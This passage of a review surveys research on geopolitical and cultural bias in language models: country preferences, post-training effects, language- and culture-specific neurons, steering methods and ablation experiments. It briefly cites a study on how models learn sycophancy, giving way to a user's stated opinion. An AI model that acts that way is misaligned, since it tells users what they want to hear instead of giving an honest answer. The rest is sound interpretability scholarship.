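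Qwen favoured Zhaodong most (+0.88) and Bretherland least (−1.03). Mistral rated Bretherland highest and put Zhaodong well below neutral. The models can't have read about the foreign policy of these countries, so the sound of a name is enough to produce part of the bias. Zhaodong is also a real city in north-eastern China, though, so the models may associate at least that name with more than its sound. Qwen's preference for Zhaodong is much smaller than its preference for China, and much of the difference could come from what the model has learned about the real country.

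They also told Qwen to answer "as neutrally as possible regardless of countries involved". On the question of who acted more justifiably, its score for China fell from +3.09 to +1.37, or from odds of about 22 to 1 to about 4 to 1. On who acted less justifiably, the score went from −3.11 to −1.99. About half of the lean toward China therefore remained, 44% on the first question and 64% on the second.

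Although Qwen had to choose a letter, it could have stayed neutral by giving both countries equal probability. The instruction substantially reduced the bias but did not remove it. *Geopolitical biases in LLMs*, which tested models on historical events that countries remember differently, also found that simple instructions like this one had a limited effect.

### Creating a preference or bringing one out

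The findings of the scripted news experiment and of Bladon and Bent are compatible, though they seem to conflict, because each study holds constant what the other varies. Pretraining text can influence a chat model's answers, and post-training can change them. Neither study measures which influence is larger.

The questions also differ, and a model that praises China's institutions might not take China's side in a dispute over a downed aircraft. No one has run Bladon and Bent's scenarios on the Llama models trained on scripted news.

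Post-training may create a preference that the base model didn't have, or it may bring out one that the model learned in pretraining. These possibilities are hard to tell apart because in either case the base model scores near zero and the chat model doesn't.

*How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that post-training can create a political lean. The researchers tuned base models on survey questions that Democrats and Republicans mostly answer differently, and varied the share of answers that matched each party. After tuning, eleven copies of one Llama model ranged from complete agreement with Republicans to 99% agreement with Democrats. Their pretraining was identical, so it can't explain the difference. The models also usually leaned further than their tuning data, so a modest slant in a company's examples could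 produce a strong one in its chatbot.

An experiment on other biases suggests the opposite. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, 2025) studied errors of judgement such as belief bias, the habit of accepting a bad argument because its conclusion sounds true. On one measure of belief bias, the base models OLMo and T5 scored close to zero (0.04 and −0.03), but after their usual instruction tuning they scored −0.32 and +0.50. This matches the pattern in Qwen and looks like evidence that tuning created the bias.

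Itzhak and colleagues then tuned OLMo on T5's instruction data and T5 on OLMo's. Across 32 biases, models with the same pretraining were more alike than models with the same tuning data. Tuning had mostly brought out tendencies the models already had. But neither set of instructions was designed to teach these biases, so the result doesn't rule out that a company could create a new bias by tuning a model on politically slanted data.

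Political opinions can also be present but weak in a base model. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, asked successive versions of OLMo 3 about eight policy issues, including migration and welfare. The base model's answers leaned the same way as those of the later versions, but less strongly. They found this by putting each statement to the model in 72 forms and sampling 30 answers to each, far more than a single forced choice provides. The tuning data leaned the same way as the pretraining text, so the study doesn't show which of the two strengthened the opinions. It covers only English and mostly domestic policy.

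Vo, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Deep and shallow biases in language models*, distinguish biases by whether they survive rewording. They asked OLMo 3 to make random choices, such as picking a butterfly or a number, then put the same choices into everyday situations. Favourite answers that survived were already common in the base model and rose only from 9.8% to 12.6% of questions during post-training. Favourites that depended on the wording rose from 8.0% to 38.9%. Qwen still favoured China when Bladon and Bent reworded the question, so its preference looks more like the kind that comes from pretraining. This is only weak evidence, because choosing a butterfly is very different from judging a military strike.

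Evidence from retrained commercial models is equally unclear. *Exporting Ideologies via AI?* (Ito and Takaguchi, 2025) found that some Chinese models retrained by Japanese companies still gave answers that were politically correct by Beijing's standards. These positions came from pretraining if the companies started with base models, but if they started with chat models, the positions may have come from the original post-training and remained after the Japanese tuning.

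### Which part of post-training?

Post-training usually consists of supervised fine-tuning on example answers, followed by preference tuning on pairs of answers with one marked as better. Bladon and Bent couldn't separate the effects of these two steps because the companies don't disclose enough about them.

Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, saved copies of Llama 3 and Qwen 3 during supervised fine-tuning and preference tuning, and measured their positions on topics such as immigration. Supervised fine-tuning changed the positions quickly, in one case mostly within the first tenth of training. Preference tuning on standard data then changed little, because the better and worse answers usually took the same position and differed in style. When Bhatia and colleagues built pairs of answers that took opposite positions, preference tuning with DPO had a large effect. So the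 content of the training examples matters at least as much as the training step in which they are used.

A comparison of two versions of OLMo 3 supports this. *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (2026) reports that a preference for harmless options appeared suddenly during DPO in the version tuned for conversation. The version tuned for reasoning also went through DPO, but its training pairs were ranked by the quality of reasoning rather than the assistant's conduct, and it never acquired the preference.

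The training stage at which a behaviour appears can also vary between models. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) traced how models in twelve families learn to give way to a user's stated opinion. In most families with a saved copy from supervised fine-tuning, more than half of the final pattern across questions was present by that stage, but in a few the pattern appeared only during preference tuning or later. A base model could already give way as much overall as the final model without showing the same pattern. A study of geopolitical bias should therefore compare which countries and scenarios a model favours at each stage, as well as its average score.

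### An experiment that could decide

Such a study is possible with OLMo 3 and Apertus, a multilingual model from Switzerland, because their developers publish copies saved during pretraining. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) lists copies of OLMo 3 7B saved roughly every 4 billion word pieces and copies of Apertus 8B saved every 210 billion. Apertus is the better choice for questions about language because OLMo's training text is mostly English.

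Researchers could put Bladon and Bent's scenarios to these copies, and to later ones from each step of post-training, in all three languages. They should include the questions that have a right answer. If a preference between countries appeared during pretraining, as soon as the model could answer those questions, it would have come from the training text. If the model answered them correctly for a long time but showed no preference until post-training, the base model would have been neutral on this test.

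Even a sudden change during post-training could mean that tuning had brought out a bias already hidden in the base model. To find out, researchers would have to vary both pretraining and post-training. They would need two base models that differ only in how their pretraining text treats China, and would tune each one separately on two sets of examples. The table gives invented scores for the two extreme possibilities.

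| Pretraining text | Tuning examples | If tuning creates the preference | If tuning brings it out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favours China | Mention no countries | 0 | +3 |
| Favours China | Favour China | +3 | +3 |
| Balanced | Mention no countries | 0 | 0 |
| Balanced | Favour China | +3 | 0 |

Comparing the first and last rows distinguishes them. A real model would probably fall in between, and its scores would then measure how much each stage contributes.

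The first row can be tested more easily for Qwen because Alibaba has published the base model. Anyone could tune it on general instructions that mention no countries and then repeat the scenarios. A score near +2.91 would mean that the preference was already in the base model. A score near zero would suggest that it came from the examples and ratings Alibaba used for tuning.

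## Neurons that respond to one language

Bladon and Bent found that Chinese prompts moved even base models towards China. To study how a text's language affects the network internally, researchers have looked at language-specific neurons, which are active mostly on text in one language or a few. Several later studies find these neurons using language activation probability entropy, a method from *Language-Specific Neurons* (Tang, Luo and colleagues, 2024).

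### Finding the neurons

A neuron "fires" on a word piece if its activation value is above zero. Tang and colleagues ran 100 million word pieces of Wikipedia text in each language through a model and recorded how often each neuron fired. For each neuron, they divided the firing rate in each language by the sum of its rates, which gives every language k a share p′(k), and then computed the entropy of the shares:

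entropy = −Σ p′(k) × log p′(k)

Entropy is low if nearly all the firing happens in one language, and it is highest if every language has an equal share. With three languages, the maximum is log 3, or 1.099. Here are three neurons with invented firing rates:

| Neuron | Russian | English | Chinese | Shares | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 72% | 4% | 4% | 0.90, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.394 |
| B | 60% | 54% | 66% | 0.33, 0.30, 0.37 | 1.095 |
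| C | 1.8% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.90, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.394 |

Neuron A is selective for Russian, and B fires about equally in all three languages. Tang and colleagues keep the 1% of neurons with the lowest entropy. To exclude neurons like C, which has the same entropy as A but hardly ever fires, they also require a high firing rate in at least one language. In Llama 2 70B, the largest model they tested, the threshold was 51.5%, which A passes and C does not.

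Mondal, Sen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Language-specific Neurons Do Not Facilitate Cross-Lingual Transfer* that the result depends on which languages the researchers include. Suppose neuron A responds to Cyrillic letters, and so fires on 72% of Ukrainian word pieces too. Adding Ukrainian to the comparison raises the neuron's entropy to 0.90, out of a new maximum of 1.39, so it might no longer qualify. A "Russian neuron" found in a study without Ukrainian may therefore not distinguish Russian from Ukrainian.

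Wikipedia editions also differ in what they write about, so a neuron that responds to Russian place names could be mistaken for one that responds to the Russian language. Rahmanisa, Andrylie and colleagues (2025) reduce this problem in *Unveiling the Influence of Amplifying Language-Specific Neurons* by using translations of the same sentences in all 18 languages they study.

Tang and colleagues found about 23,000 language-specific neurons among the 2.29 million in Llama 2 70B. English had only 836, while each of the other six languages had about 5,000 to 6,000. Chinese and Japanese shared about a quarter of theirs, probably because their writing systems have many characters in common. Consistent with this overlap, Waight and colleagues found that training a model on scripted Chinese news also changed its answers in Japanese, although they didn't examine neurons.

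### A shared space that leans towards English

The language-specific neurons in Llama 2 70B are mostly near the two ends of the network. The second layer has about 7,000, layers 5 to 47 have about 100 each, and the last four layers have more than 1,000 each. Tang and colleagues also compared the model's activations for translations of the same text. These activations quickly became more alike in the early layers, were most alike in the middle, and diverged again towards the output.

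They explain this by a conversion into a shared representation and back, much like the route that *Paths Not Taken* proposes for factual questions.

Several results suggest that this shared representation is closer to English than to other languages. Tang and colleagues took the activations for texts in one language, subtracted that language's average and added another language's average. In Llama 2 70B, the activations for translations of the same text matched best when the added average was from English. In BLOOM, whose training text is more balanced across languages, several languages had this central role, including English and Chinese.

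In *How do Large Language Models Handle Multilingualism?*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) converted the activations at each layer into the word pieces they most resembled. For questions in languages other than English, these were mostly English in the middle layers and mostly non-English in the early and late layers. This doesn't prove that the model "thinks in English", because the conversion can only produce existing word pieces. A concept that belonged to no language could still come out as an English word if most of the training text was in English.

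The language that dominates a model's middle layers also depends on its training. Zhao and colleagues found that Chinese dominated these layers in a version of Llama adapted to Chinese, even for questions in other languages.

In newer models, language-specific neurons are less concentrated near the input and output. *Language Arithmetics* (Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues, 2025) applied the entropy method to four models in 21 languages. In Llama 3.1 8B, most of the language-specific neurons were in layers 17 to 28 of 32, with few near the input. English again had the fewest, with 61 compared with 681 for Chinese.

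### Where a difference of opinion could arise

If a model's middle layers contained no information about the prompt language, it would give the same answer about who owns Crimea in Russian and Ukrainian. A model that names a different country in each language must therefore process the two questions differently somewhere.

The difference could start near the input. The disputed islands are called Diaoyu in Chinese and Senkaku in Japanese, and the two names may bring up different associations in the model.

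The bias could also arise in the middle layers. Zhao and colleagues propose that attention heads there reason in English while feed-forward blocks supply knowledge from many languages. Their evidence is that, in the middle layers of Mistral 7B, the number of language-specific neurons falls in the attention heads but stays about the same in the feed-forward blocks. If the feed-forward blocks retrieved different accounts of a war for questions in Russian and Ukrainian, the model could reach different conclusions even while reasoning in English.

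Late layers could add a slant through word choice. This might explain why ChatGPT gave Smirnov the same facts in both languages but called the letter's signatories a "quasi-elite" only in Russian.

All of this is inference, because Tang, Zhao and their colleagues traced languages and tasks through the layers but did not trace opinions. Activation patching could help locate where the difference between languages arises, by copying middle-layer activations from a Russian question about Crimea into the model's run on the same question in Ukrainian. If the answer changed from Ukraine to Russia, the difference would already have been present at the patched layer.

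### Setting the neurons to zero

When Tang and colleagues set one language's neurons to zero, perplexity rose mainly in that language. They also had Llama 2 70B answer open-ended questions and asked GPT-4 to score the answers from 1 to 10. The table shows some of the scores.

| Neurons set to zero | Chinese answers | French answers | Spanish answers | Vietnamese answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.30 | 4.19 | 3.51 | 3.70 |
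| Chinese | 2.46 | 3.56 | 2.96 | 3.64 |
| French | 3.69 | 2.50 | 2.29 | 3.01 |
| Vietnamese | 3.93 | 3.19 | 2.49 | 2.74 |

Removing a language's neurons always hurt performance in that language, while removing random neurons never changed a score by more than 0.26. But the damage was less selective than the perplexity results suggest, since removing the Vietnamese neurons lowered the French and Spanish scores by slightly more than the Vietnamese score.

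In one example, the model had to write in simplified Chinese about reaching the summit of Everest. Without its Chinese neurons, it still wrote about a climber's excitement, but in traditional characters mixed with English, so removing the neurons affected the language more than the content.

Zhao and colleagues found even greater damage. They identified neurons, including parts of the attention heads, by how much each one changes a layer's output. Removing the identified neurons, 0.13% of the total, cut the average score for summaries in French, Chinese, Spanish and Russian from 26.6 to 0.4, while removing the same number at random had no effect.

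The damage from setting neurons to zero also depends on the task. In tests by Mondal and colleagues, Llama 3.1's accuracy at judging whether one sentence follows from another barely changed in Vietnamese, from 80.5% to 79.8%. When the model had to find the answer to a question in a passage, its share of exact answers fell from 56% to 33% in Chinese and from 38% to 23% in Hindi. Mondal and colleagues conclude that the intervention does little harm to task performance, but their figures support this only for the first task. The results may differ because choosing a label takes less command of a language than producing an answer in it.

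### Changing the output language

Activating language-specific neurons can make a model write in another language. Kojima, Okimura and colleagues (2024), in *On the Multilingual Ability of Decoder-based Pre-trained Language Models*, tested how well each neuron's activation distinguishes one language from five others. For each language, they selected the 1,000 neurons with the strongest positive link and the 1,000 with the strongest negative link, together less than 1% of any model's neurons. While the model ran, they fixed each selected neuron's activation at its median for the target language.

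They then asked Llama 2 7B to translate English sentences into "a target language" without saying which. Fixing the German neurons raised the share of answers in German from 0% to 66%, and fixing the Chinese ones raised the share in Chinese from 1% to 76%.

Naming the language in the prompt mostly cancelled the effect. When the prompt asked for German, activating the French, Spanish, Japanese or Chinese neurons produced those languages at most 3% of the time. But activating the Chinese neurons overrode a request for Japanese in 96% of cases, probably because the two languages share many neurons in this model. Activating the German neurons when the prompt already asked for German made the translations worse. Holding more and more neurons at fixed values eventually made the text nonsensical.

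Gurgurov and colleagues call their approach language arithmetic. They set the neurons for the question's language to zero, then add the target language's average activation to that language's neurons instead of overwriting their values. With Llama 3.1 8B, this switched the language of 55% of answers to six simple questions, compared with 43% for overwriting. Language arithmetic worked best for languages with plenty of training text.

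Rahmanisa and colleagues report a success rate of over 90%, but they measure something much weaker. They take a sentence with a missing fact and compare the probability of the correct answer in two languages:

δ = log P(answer in target language) − log P(answer in original language)

A trial counts as a success if activating the target language's neurons raises δ at all. A change from −5 to −4.9 would count, although the original language would still be 134 times as likely as the target language.

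### Effects on other abilities

Rahmanisa and colleagues tested in six models whether activating a language's neurons improves answers in that language, as it might if the neurons carried the language's knowledge or skills. Activating the neurons of the language in use changed average accuracy by −0.8 to +1.3 percentage points, depending on the model and task. Activating another language's neurons lowered accuracy by 3.4 to 7.2 points on a test of what pronouns refer to, and by 1.4 to 6.0 points on a test of cause and effect.

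In the translation tests, activating French neurons made one 7B model more likely to translate into French but didn't improve the quality of its translations. When the prompt didn't name the target language, activation raised the model's translation score by about 25 points, from almost zero. When the prompt did ask for French, the score fell from 30.5 to 29.1.

Mondal and colleagues tried to transfer skills between languages. They trained Llama 3.1 and Mistral Nemo in English on a sentence task and a question task, then tested them in languages such as Hindi, Urdu and Vietnamese while overwriting the neurons specific to the test language. Any gains on the sentence task were below one point, and scores on the question task often fell. Training only the language-specific neurons didn't help either, and randomly chosen neurons gave similar results.

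Gurgurov and colleagues got better results with the same two models. Activating the neurons for a language, or for a related one, mostly brought modest gains or made no difference, but activating those for a distant language sometimes made results worse. They attribute the better results to adding to the activations, which preserves more of what the neurons were already computing.

Another likely reason is that they didn't train their models on the tasks beforehand. Steering a model towards the right output language helps more when it hasn't been trained on the task, as the French translations showed. Mondal and colleagues' models had already learned their tasks, so overwriting neurons could disrupt more. Mondal and colleagues suspect that many of these neurons have other functions besides identifying a language.

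### Steering with vectors and sparse features

Gurgurov, Al Ghussin and colleagues (2026), in *CLaS-Bench*, compared ways of controlling the output language with 70 questions in 32 languages. They measured the share of answers in the target language (F) and how relevant the answers were to the question (R), then combined the two:

score = 2 × F × R / (F + R)

A method that always switched the language but whose answers were only half as relevant as they could be would score 67 out of 100. These are the averages for Llama 3.1 8B:

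| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Steering vector from average activations | 84.5 |
| Language-specific neurons | 80.1 |
| Asking for the language, in English | 67.7 |
| Asking for the language, in that language | 67.3 |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 42.3 |

The simple difference-of-averages method scores best, but only slightly better than intervening on the neurons, and in *Language Arithmetics* a version of it did slightly worse. The comparison also gives steering an advantage over prompting, because each steering score comes from the best combination of settings, while the prompts used fixed wordings.

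Scores varied widely between languages, which the averages don't show. The steering vector scored 97.0 for Russian and 92.9 for Ukrainian, but 15.6 for Maltese and 8.5 for Tibetan. Asking in English scored 68.7 for Maltese and 33.5 for Tibetan. Steering therefore works worst in languages with little training text, where the model's weak command of the language can also distort audits.

Sparse autoencoder features are an attempt to find cleaner units than neurons, which often respond to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network that learns to rewrite a layer's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large collection:

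activations ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + … + a constant

Each direction d is a feature, and f is its strength on a particular word piece. Training keeps almost all the strengths at zero, so any one text uses only a small fraction of the features. For Gemma 2 9B, the autoencoder represents each layer's 3,584 activations using 16,384 features. A researcher can find a feature that is strong only on French text, raise its strength and convert the sum back into activations.

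In *Causal Language Control in Multilingual Transformers via Sparse Feature Steering* (2025), Chou, Liu and colleagues looked for the features that differed most between English sentences and their translations. Changing a single feature in one layer of a Gemma 2 model switched English output to Chinese, Japanese, Spanish or French in up to 90% of cases.

Many features that are active on French text are also active on any other text, because they respond to things like punctuation. *LangFIR* (Wong, Sajjad and Siddique, 2026) filters these out by discarding every feature that also responds to random strings of word pieces. In Llama 3.1 8B, this usually left fewer than five features per language. Removing the strongest two in a layer made the model worse at predicting text in that language but hardly affected the others. English was again the exception. Removing its features did almost nothing,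 as one would expect if the middle layers represent concepts in a form close to English.

Steering with these few features worked slightly better than the simple recipe, whereas CLaS-Bench used the average difference across all features and got a poor result. *Multilingual Steering by Design* (2026) reports that autoencoders trained on text in many languages steer better than ones trained only on English. The advantage was clear for Gemma 2 and less clear for Llama 3.1.

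Whether steering works better than naming the language in the prompt depends on the task. On a combined measure of correct language and translation quality, the models Wong and colleagues tested scored 21.8 with steering and 30.8 with prompting. When the models had to read an English passage and answer questions about it in another language, they scored 19.4 with steering and 10.8 with prompting. The long English passage led the prompted models to keep answering in English.

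### Output language and political position

All these studies measure output language, fluency or accuracy, and none measures which side an answer takes. CLaS-Bench includes questions of opinion, such as whether humanity has a moral duty to explore space or should solve Earth's problems first, but a relevant answer in fluent German gets full marks whichever view it defends.

A few published outputs suggest that steering a model into another language can also change the content of its answers. In *Language Arithmetics*, a model that was asked in Russian where it was from and steered into German answered that it came from Germany. When it was asked its name in French and steered into Korean, it gave a Korean name. The model seems to have inferred an identity from the language it was writing, much as models did with Kim and Kim's questions about "your country".

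Chou and colleagues had a model complete the sentence "Artificial intelligence is important because". In English, it wrote about solving problems and curing diseases. When they steered the model into French, it wrote that companies must prepare for a digital future. They show only one sampled completion per language, so the difference may be due to chance.

Neither example involves a dispute. Suppose a model answers "Russia" when asked in Russian who Crimea belongs to, and researchers then steer it to answer in Ukrainian. It might still name Russia, which would mean that its position follows the language of the question. If it named Ukraine instead, its position would follow the language it writes in. Either answer, written in Ukrainian, would fully pass a test of output language.

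Damage from ablation can look like a change of position. Removing a model's Russian neurons could weaken its comprehension of Russian, which would move its score towards zero on a scale like Chupilkin's. A lower bias score after ablation is therefore weak evidence that the model's position changed, unless the model can still answer simple factual questions in the same language.

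## Neurons tied to a culture or a bias

Language-specific neurons mostly affect which language a model writes and how well it writes it. Differences in political answers across languages might instead depend on neurons that respond to a culture. Culture neurons could in principle be separate from language neurons, because people can write about China in English and about Denmark in Russian.

Namazifard and Galke (2025), in *Isolating Culture Neurons in Multilingual Large Language Models*, tried to separate neurons tied to a culture from those tied to its language. They gathered 69 datasets for six cultures, each paired with one language (English, German, Danish, Chinese, Russian or Persian). The datasets include proverbs, poems, rules of etiquette and survey answers rewritten as statements, such as *Familie ist wichtig in meinem Leben* ("Family is important in my life").

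They applied the entropy method twice, then subtracted one result from the other:

1. They ran Wikipedia text in the six languages through a model and kept the 1% of neurons with the lowest entropy as language-specific neurons.
2. They did the same with the cultural text to get culture-specific neurons.
3. They removed from each culture's list any neuron that was also on the list for its language, and called the rest "pure" culture neurons.

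On average across Llama 2 7B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 12B, 56.7% of the culture neurons were pure. Most were in the upper layers, near the output.

Setting a culture's neurons to zero raised perplexity on new text from that culture. In Llama 3.1 8B, the pure neurons alone caused about 76.3% of the increase. Perplexity on text from the other five cultures barely changed, and zeroing the same number of random neurons had almost no effect. Namazifard and Galke conclude that the models hold much of their cultural knowledge in neurons that are largely independent of language.

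### How pure are the pure neurons?

The controls show that the neurons matter for predicting the kind of text used to find them, but not that the neurons respond to culture rather than language.

The share of culture neurons that count as pure depends on the cut-off for calling a neuron language-specific. Suppose a model has 1,000 culture neurons, and 430 of them are among the 1% most language-specific. The other 570, or 57%, count as pure. If the next 1% contained another 250, a 2% cut-off would reduce the pure share to 32% in the same model.

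The two lists also come from different kinds of text. A neuron that responds to informal Chinese would often fire on dialogue and slang but rarely on Wikipedia. It could therefore pass as a pure culture neuron even if it responds only to a style of Chinese.

Each culture's texts are mostly in its own language, so the Chinese and Danish collections differ in language as well as culture. A better test would include Danish texts about Chinese customs and Chinese texts about Danish ones. A neuron for Chinese culture should respond to the first set and not the second.

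Namazifard and Galke found no pure neuron common to all six cultures, which they take as a sign that cultural representations are highly specific. But the entropy method could not have selected a neuron that fired equally for all six.

A replication casts more doubt on the separation. Yamamoto, Kumon and colleagues (2025), in *Neuron-Level Analysis of Cultural Understanding in Large Language Models*, ran the published code on Gemma 3 12B and got these counts:

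| Culture | Culture neurons | Pure neurons | Pure share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danish | 412 | 60 | 15% |
| German | 477 | 80 | 17% |
| Russian | 810 | 221 | 27% |
| Persian | 718 | 264 | 37% |
| English | 1,059 | 644 | 61% |
| Chinese | 3,897 | 2,462 | 63% |

About half of the culture neurons were pure, which is close to the original average, but two-thirds of the pure ones were Chinese. Masking the pure neurons (setting them to zero) had little effect on perplexity for any culture. Yamamoto and colleagues suspect that most of the culture neurons are really language neurons. They used the chat version of Gemma, while the original study used the base version, which may explain part of the discrepancy.

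When they also asked the model cultural questions in English, masking the language neurons, the culture neurons or the pure neurons hardly changed its accuracy. If the Chinese culture neurons held knowledge about China, masking them should have made the model do worse on questions about China in any language, including English.

Even a perfect separation would reveal little about opinions, because perplexity measures how well a model predicts a text, not whether it agrees with it. Suppose that ablation has this effect on how a model completes the German survey statement:

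| Ending | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| "important" | 60% | 30% |
| "unimportant" | 20% | 10% |

Perplexity rises for both versions of the statement, but "important" is still three times as likely as the alternative. The same could happen with a sentence about who owns Crimea. Namazifard and Galke acknowledge that they measured only perplexity and call for tests of the model's behaviour.

### Neurons that help with cultural questions

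Yamamoto and colleagues developed another method, which selects neurons by their effect on answers. For each neuron, they compute

score = activation × slope

where the slope is how fast the probability of the correct answer rises as the activation increases. If a neuron has an activation of 2 and a slope of 0.03, its score is 0.06, so setting it to zero should lower the probability by about 6 percentage points. This is an approximation, because the slope may change along the way, but it avoids having to switch off hundreds of thousands of neurons one at a time.

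The questions are about everyday life, such as which snack is common among preschool children in the UK. To exclude neurons that merely help with multiple-choice tests, the researchers subtract the score each neuron gets when the model sees the answer options without the question. They also discard neurons that matter for finding a country's name in a short passage, a task that requires no cultural knowledge.

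They first looked for neurons that help with questions about any culture, using questions about food, work and sport. They then tested the models on questions about education, family and holidays. The table shows accuracy in percent for three of the six models, with a test of common sense for comparison.

| Model | Neurons masked | Everyday culture | Common sense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | None | 64.2 | 79.7 |
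| | Random | 63.6 | 79.2 |
| | Culture | 37.9 | 75.1 |
| Qwen 3 14B | None | 66.0 | 81.8 |
| | Random | 65.5 | 80.9 |
| | Culture | 35.8 | 75.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | None | 60.2 | 76.7 |
| | Random | 57.8 | 72.8 |
| | Culture | 32.2 | 52.0 |

Masking less than 1% of the neurons removed most of the models' ability to answer the culture questions, given that guessing would score 25%. The damage was mostly limited to culture in Gemma and Qwen, but Llama also lost about 25 points on common sense, so its masked neurons are clearly not specific to culture.

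They then looked for neurons tied to each of eight countries. On average across the six models, masking the neurons for Mexico hurt answers about Mexico most and answers about Spain second most. Other results fit shared history or geography less well. Masking the neurons for South Korea hurt answers about China more than answers about North Korea. Masking the neurons for China hurt answers about China most and answers about Spain second most.

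The strongest neuron for Iran in Gemma 3 12B helped with only 38% of the questions about Iran, so it seems to encode particular facts rather than a general signal that the question is about Iran. Masking it might make the model worse at answering questions about some Iranian customs, but there is little reason to expect it to change how the model portrays Iran's government.

One of the tests does involve opinions, because the model had to predict how most people in a given country had answered a survey about values. Masking the general culture neurons lowered Gemma 3 12B's score from 64.1 to 58.5 but raised phi-4's from 65.0 to 66.5. This test measures how well a model predicts other people's opinions, and a model can correctly predict that most Russians hold a view without expressing that view as its own.

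The two methods also find neurons in different places. The neurons that help with cultural questions are mostly in the early and middle layers rather than the upper ones. Yamamoto and colleagues suggest that the upper-layer neurons respond to word patterns typical of a culture's text. This would fit the earlier evidence that late layers turn a shared representation into a particular language.

A model can also have cultural knowledge without using it. In *Cultural Binding Heads in Language Models*, Floro and Benedetto (2026) studied how models link a cultural item, such as a traditional garment, to the group it belongs to. In each of eight models, they found two or three attention heads that contribute to this link. Blocking the connection in these heads weakened the link by 9–23%. Amplifying the connection two- or threefold made the models 1–3 percentage points better at recognising when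 cultural groups should be treated differently.

The models encoded three to six times as much information about such links as they used. A geopolitical answer could similarly change between languages because the model uses different parts of the same information in each. The attention heads that Floro and Benedetto found in chat models also worked in the base models, which suggests the mechanism forms during pretraining.

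### Stereotypes in four languages

Social bias is closer to geopolitical bias than knowledge of snacks is, because both biases involve favouring one group over another. In *Social Bias Neurons in Multilingual Language Models*, Gamboa, Feng and Lee (2026) looked for the neurons behind stereotypes about nationality, gender, religion and four other characteristics. They tested three chat models in English, Chinese, German and Filipino.

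To find bias neurons, the researchers gave the models sentences with a blank, such as "[...] are always too sensitive about things", and compared the probabilities of "women" and "men". They then raised each neuron's activation in steps from zero to its normal value and estimated how much this increased the difference between the two probabilities. They classed the neurons that increased it most as bias neurons.

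They measured the effect of removing these neurons with a different test. Each question describes two people but leaves out the information needed to answer, so the right answer is "unknown". The bias score is

bias = (1 − accuracy) × (2 × stereotyped share − 1)

where the stereotyped share is the proportion of stereotyped answers among all answers that name a person. If a model correctly answers "unknown" 40% of the time and three-quarters of its other answers are stereotyped, its score is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3.

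Setting the bias neurons to zero lowered bias in all three models, but it also lowered their accuracy on general knowledge tests in the four languages.

| Model | Bias before | Bias after | Change in bias | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.47 | 0.07 | −85% | 53.5% | 43.2% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 0.39 | 0.29 | −26% | 41.0% | 39.5% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.60 | 0.47 | −22% | 57.1% | 52.7% |

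Llama's bias almost disappeared, but its accuracy also fell by 10.3 points. A model that picked answers at random would score zero for bias, because only half of the people it named would fit the stereotype. Some of Llama's improvement may therefore come from more random answers rather than less stereotyping. The share of "unknown" answers would help to separate the two, since a less biased model should give that answer more often. OLMo's bias fell by less, but its result is more convincing because its accuracy fell by only 1.5 points.

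Gamboa and colleagues also used the entropy method to compare stereotyped sentences with Wikipedia text. Removing the neurons it found reduced bias by 20% in Llama, 5% in OLMo and 1% in Gemma. Neurons that fire on a kind of text evidently don't always produce the model's answers, which is another reason to be cautious about culture neurons found through entropy.

Gamboa and colleagues then found the 500 strongest bias neurons for each language. Any two languages shared between 6.6% and 30.6% of them, with the most overlap between English and Chinese in Llama. The researchers conclude that the neurons for each language are largely distinct. The overlap is still far greater than chance would produce. Two random sets of 500 from Llama's roughly 459,000 feed-forward neurons would usually share one neuron or none, while English and Chinese share 153.

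The sentences also differ between languages. The Filipino set covers only gender and sexuality, so its neurons could differ from the English ones because of topic rather than language. A stronger test would remove the English bias neurons and measure bias in Chinese. If the Chinese bias remained, the two languages would depend on different mechanisms.

Neurons overlapped more between kinds of bias than between languages. In Gemma, the neurons for nationality bias overlapped by an average of 60% with those for each other kind of bias, so removing them would probably also affect stereotypes about religion or class. Nationality bias here means stereotypes about people from a country, so a model could lose it and still favor that country in a border dispute.

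### Activating the neurons for a country

In an early study, *Geographic and Geopolitical Biases of Language Models* (2022), Faisal and Anastasopoulos intervened directly on neurons tied to particular countries. They looked for these "expert units" for 67 countries in three small models, including GPT-2 and the multilingual BLOOM. For each country, they collected 100 news sentences that mention it and 300 that do not, then selected the units in each layer that best distinguished the two sets.

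The units for neighbouring countries tended to overlap. Linking the countries with the most similar units produced Latin American, African and European groups, even though the input contained no map.

They then fixed one country's units at their usual values for text mentioning that country, and had the model continue a prompt about another country. For example, they could activate the units for China and give the model the opening "However in Spain". They did this for every pair of countries, generating about 112,000 sentences in each of eight languages, and counted the people, places and organisations in the text by country of origin.

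Powerful countries dominated the generated text regardless of how the researchers intervened. The United States accounted for about 11.5% of the names, and in all eight languages the ten most common countries took up a larger share of the generated text than of real news. The country in the prompt generally influenced the text more than the country whose units the researchers had activated.

Faisal and Anastasopoulos call this over-representation "geopolitical favouritism", but it measures how often a country is mentioned, not whether the text supports it. A sentence that condemns Russia's invasion and one that defends it both count as mentions of Russia. The comparison with news also doesn't show how much the intervention contributed, because the same models might over-represent powerful countries without it.

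The intervention sometimes changed the language of the output. When the researchers activated the units for Argentina and gave BLOOM an English prompt about Colombia, more than half of the sentences came out in Spanish. BLOOM seems to link countries to their languages so closely that it is hard to change one without the other.

### Testing language components on political answers

A few experiments study values that are closer to political positions. *Following the Whispers of Values* (2025) switched off neurons linked to Chinese social values in four models and measured how often the models still supported those values in English and Chinese. Support fell mostly for the value whose neurons were off. Neurons found with Chinese text had a larger effect than those found with English text, so the language used to find a component can matter even when the component is tied to a value.

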